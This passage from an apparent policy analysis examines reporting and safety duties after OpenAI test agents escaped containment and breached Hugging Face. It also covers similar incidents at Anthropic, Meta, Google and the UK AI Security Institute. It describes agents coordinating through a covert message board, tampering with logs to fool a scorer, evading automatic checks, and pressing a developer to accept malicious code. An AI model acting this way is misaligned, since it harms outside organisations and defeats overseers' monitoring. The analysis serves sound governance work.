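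Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report with the Office on its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software library, or on a case in which agents used a German-language website as a message board. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems activity in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty narrowly. The RubyGems case also illustrates Kwon and Casper's circular problem, since the Office could hardly have asked about activity that only OpenAI and a few outside researchers knew about.

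Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex that the Office's powers ultimately amount to fines. The Office can also restrict or recall a model, but that power is of little use when the model has no customers. The unit responsible had 36 staff when the Office's powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

### American reporting duties and other consequences

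In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examine the incident under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Only California's law was in force in July, but all three define a critical safety incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm of a kind that the breach did not cause.

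That leaves deception of the developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought ExploitGym was arguably not such a test, because it tests hacking in a controlled environment and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet.

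Evidence published in August makes deception much easier to establish. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions so that the scorer would not detect cheating. The scorer was part of the developer's own test, so this looks like deception against the developer. It is still debatable whether the incident showed a higher catastrophic risk. A company could argue that stolen code falls far short of mass casualties, while a regulator could answer that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack without human direction is the kind of evidence the law was meant to capture. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still thought that no known breakout had clearly met the legal standard.

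Arnold and Llerena object that these laws ask for information in the wrong order. A company has to report only if an agent was deceptive, but an official may need a full investigation to find out whether it was. They propose requiring brief reports about a much wider range of events, including unexpected abilities and security failures, and longer reports only for serious cases. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. They also want agencies to have powers to investigate, because current laws require little more than a date and a summary. Wider reporting could produce many trivial notices, but the Hugging Face breach shows that the current definition can leave out a case nearly everyone would want officials to know about.

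State attorneys general have used their general powers instead. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and 15 states had already told the company to preserve its documents. Prosecutors would struggle to use the main federal hacking law, because it requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, and no person at OpenAI directed the attack.

Later incidents have sustained the pressure for mandatory reports. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox, and later apologised. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Auditors could examine test environments like the one that failed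 in July if the companies let them look at research models as well as products.

### Incidents at Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own models. Constantin reports that one of them gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic published a report on its models' breakouts, and Fischer and Presta describe the report as comprehensive.

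Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked it for comment.

In the EU, the Act could, on Pistillo's reading, cover an attack by an agent doing real work for a company's staff, but the same attack during a pre-release test might be exempt. The harm to the owner of the affected computers would be the same in both cases.

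Government testers have had similar incidents. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Mondaq (2026). These incidents suggest that a law on dangerous tests should cover whoever runs the test, including a government laboratory. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including trying to persuade a real software developer to accept malicious code. This does not establish that Anthropic's models are generally more dangerous than OpenAI's, partly because the institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its safety filters on.

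### Would earlier duties have prevented the breach?

By late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. California's law already required OpenAI to publish and follow a framework that covered internal use. The company had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies assess and reduce a model's risks throughout its life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An earlier trigger would have helped only if the duties it imposed had forced someone to act on the warnings.

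A duty to stop the test would have had the best chance of preventing the breach. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents using the message board to move through the company's network, but let the test continue. The alert was clearly genuine, so OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts would have required a pause if the company had classed it as severe. The pause would have come two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

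A pause alone would not have been enough. OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July, and security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared service, but the agents found another way out on the day the rebuild was finished. The company needed a condition for restarting as well as a rule for stopping. American chemical plants have to consider the effects on safety before they restart a changed process. A similar rule could have required OpenAI to explain why agents were communicating, and show that they no longer could, before it resumed the tests. Someone other than the team waiting for the results should decide whether to restart.

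A duty to report failures of containment, even without harm, might also have helped. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the behaviour seen in late May, a report would have been due by about mid-June. Officials probably would not have intervened within the next four weeks. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to collect the facts and sign the report, so the leaders in charge in July would have been more likely to know about them. The rules for genetically modified microbes have the same advantage because they require immediate reports of accidents.

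OpenAI believes that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It already monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents this way, but not these tests. A legal duty to monitor would have covered them. OpenAI's estimate is probably too favourable, because it improved its monitor after the incident using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. The June alert also shows that a warning achieves little if staff are free to carry on. Still, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents put less effort into avoiding humans than into evading automatic checks, so even occasional human review might have exposed them.

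A HAZOP or STPA study before the tests could have identified the weak point without finding the specific software flaws, which were unknown at the time. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, yet many could reach a single service that had an internet connection. A team that assumed the agents were hostile would have asked what would happen if that service failed to isolate them. But OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, so a study by people who shared the company's confidence might have missed the weak point too.

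Part of the test's purpose was to measure what the models could do without a public product's safeguards, so requiring all of them would have defeated that purpose. But OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Some of these protections might have been compatible with the test, though they would not have made it safe on their own. If a hundredfold reduction had applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained, and one agent's discovery was often enough to show the others what to do.

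Requiring official permission before the tests would have worked only if the authority had checked OpenAI's claims about the environment. Permission would also have had to be required before training, because the agents first broke out during training.

Other duties would almost certainly have made no difference. The AI Office would have learned from a notice of the model's training compute that the model existed, but not that its agents were sending messages. A copyright policy and a summary of the training data are unrelated to the breach. A transparency report would not have been due, because the model had not been released. Stronger protection against theft of the model's weights would not have stopped the agents, because they attacked Hugging Face while the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers.
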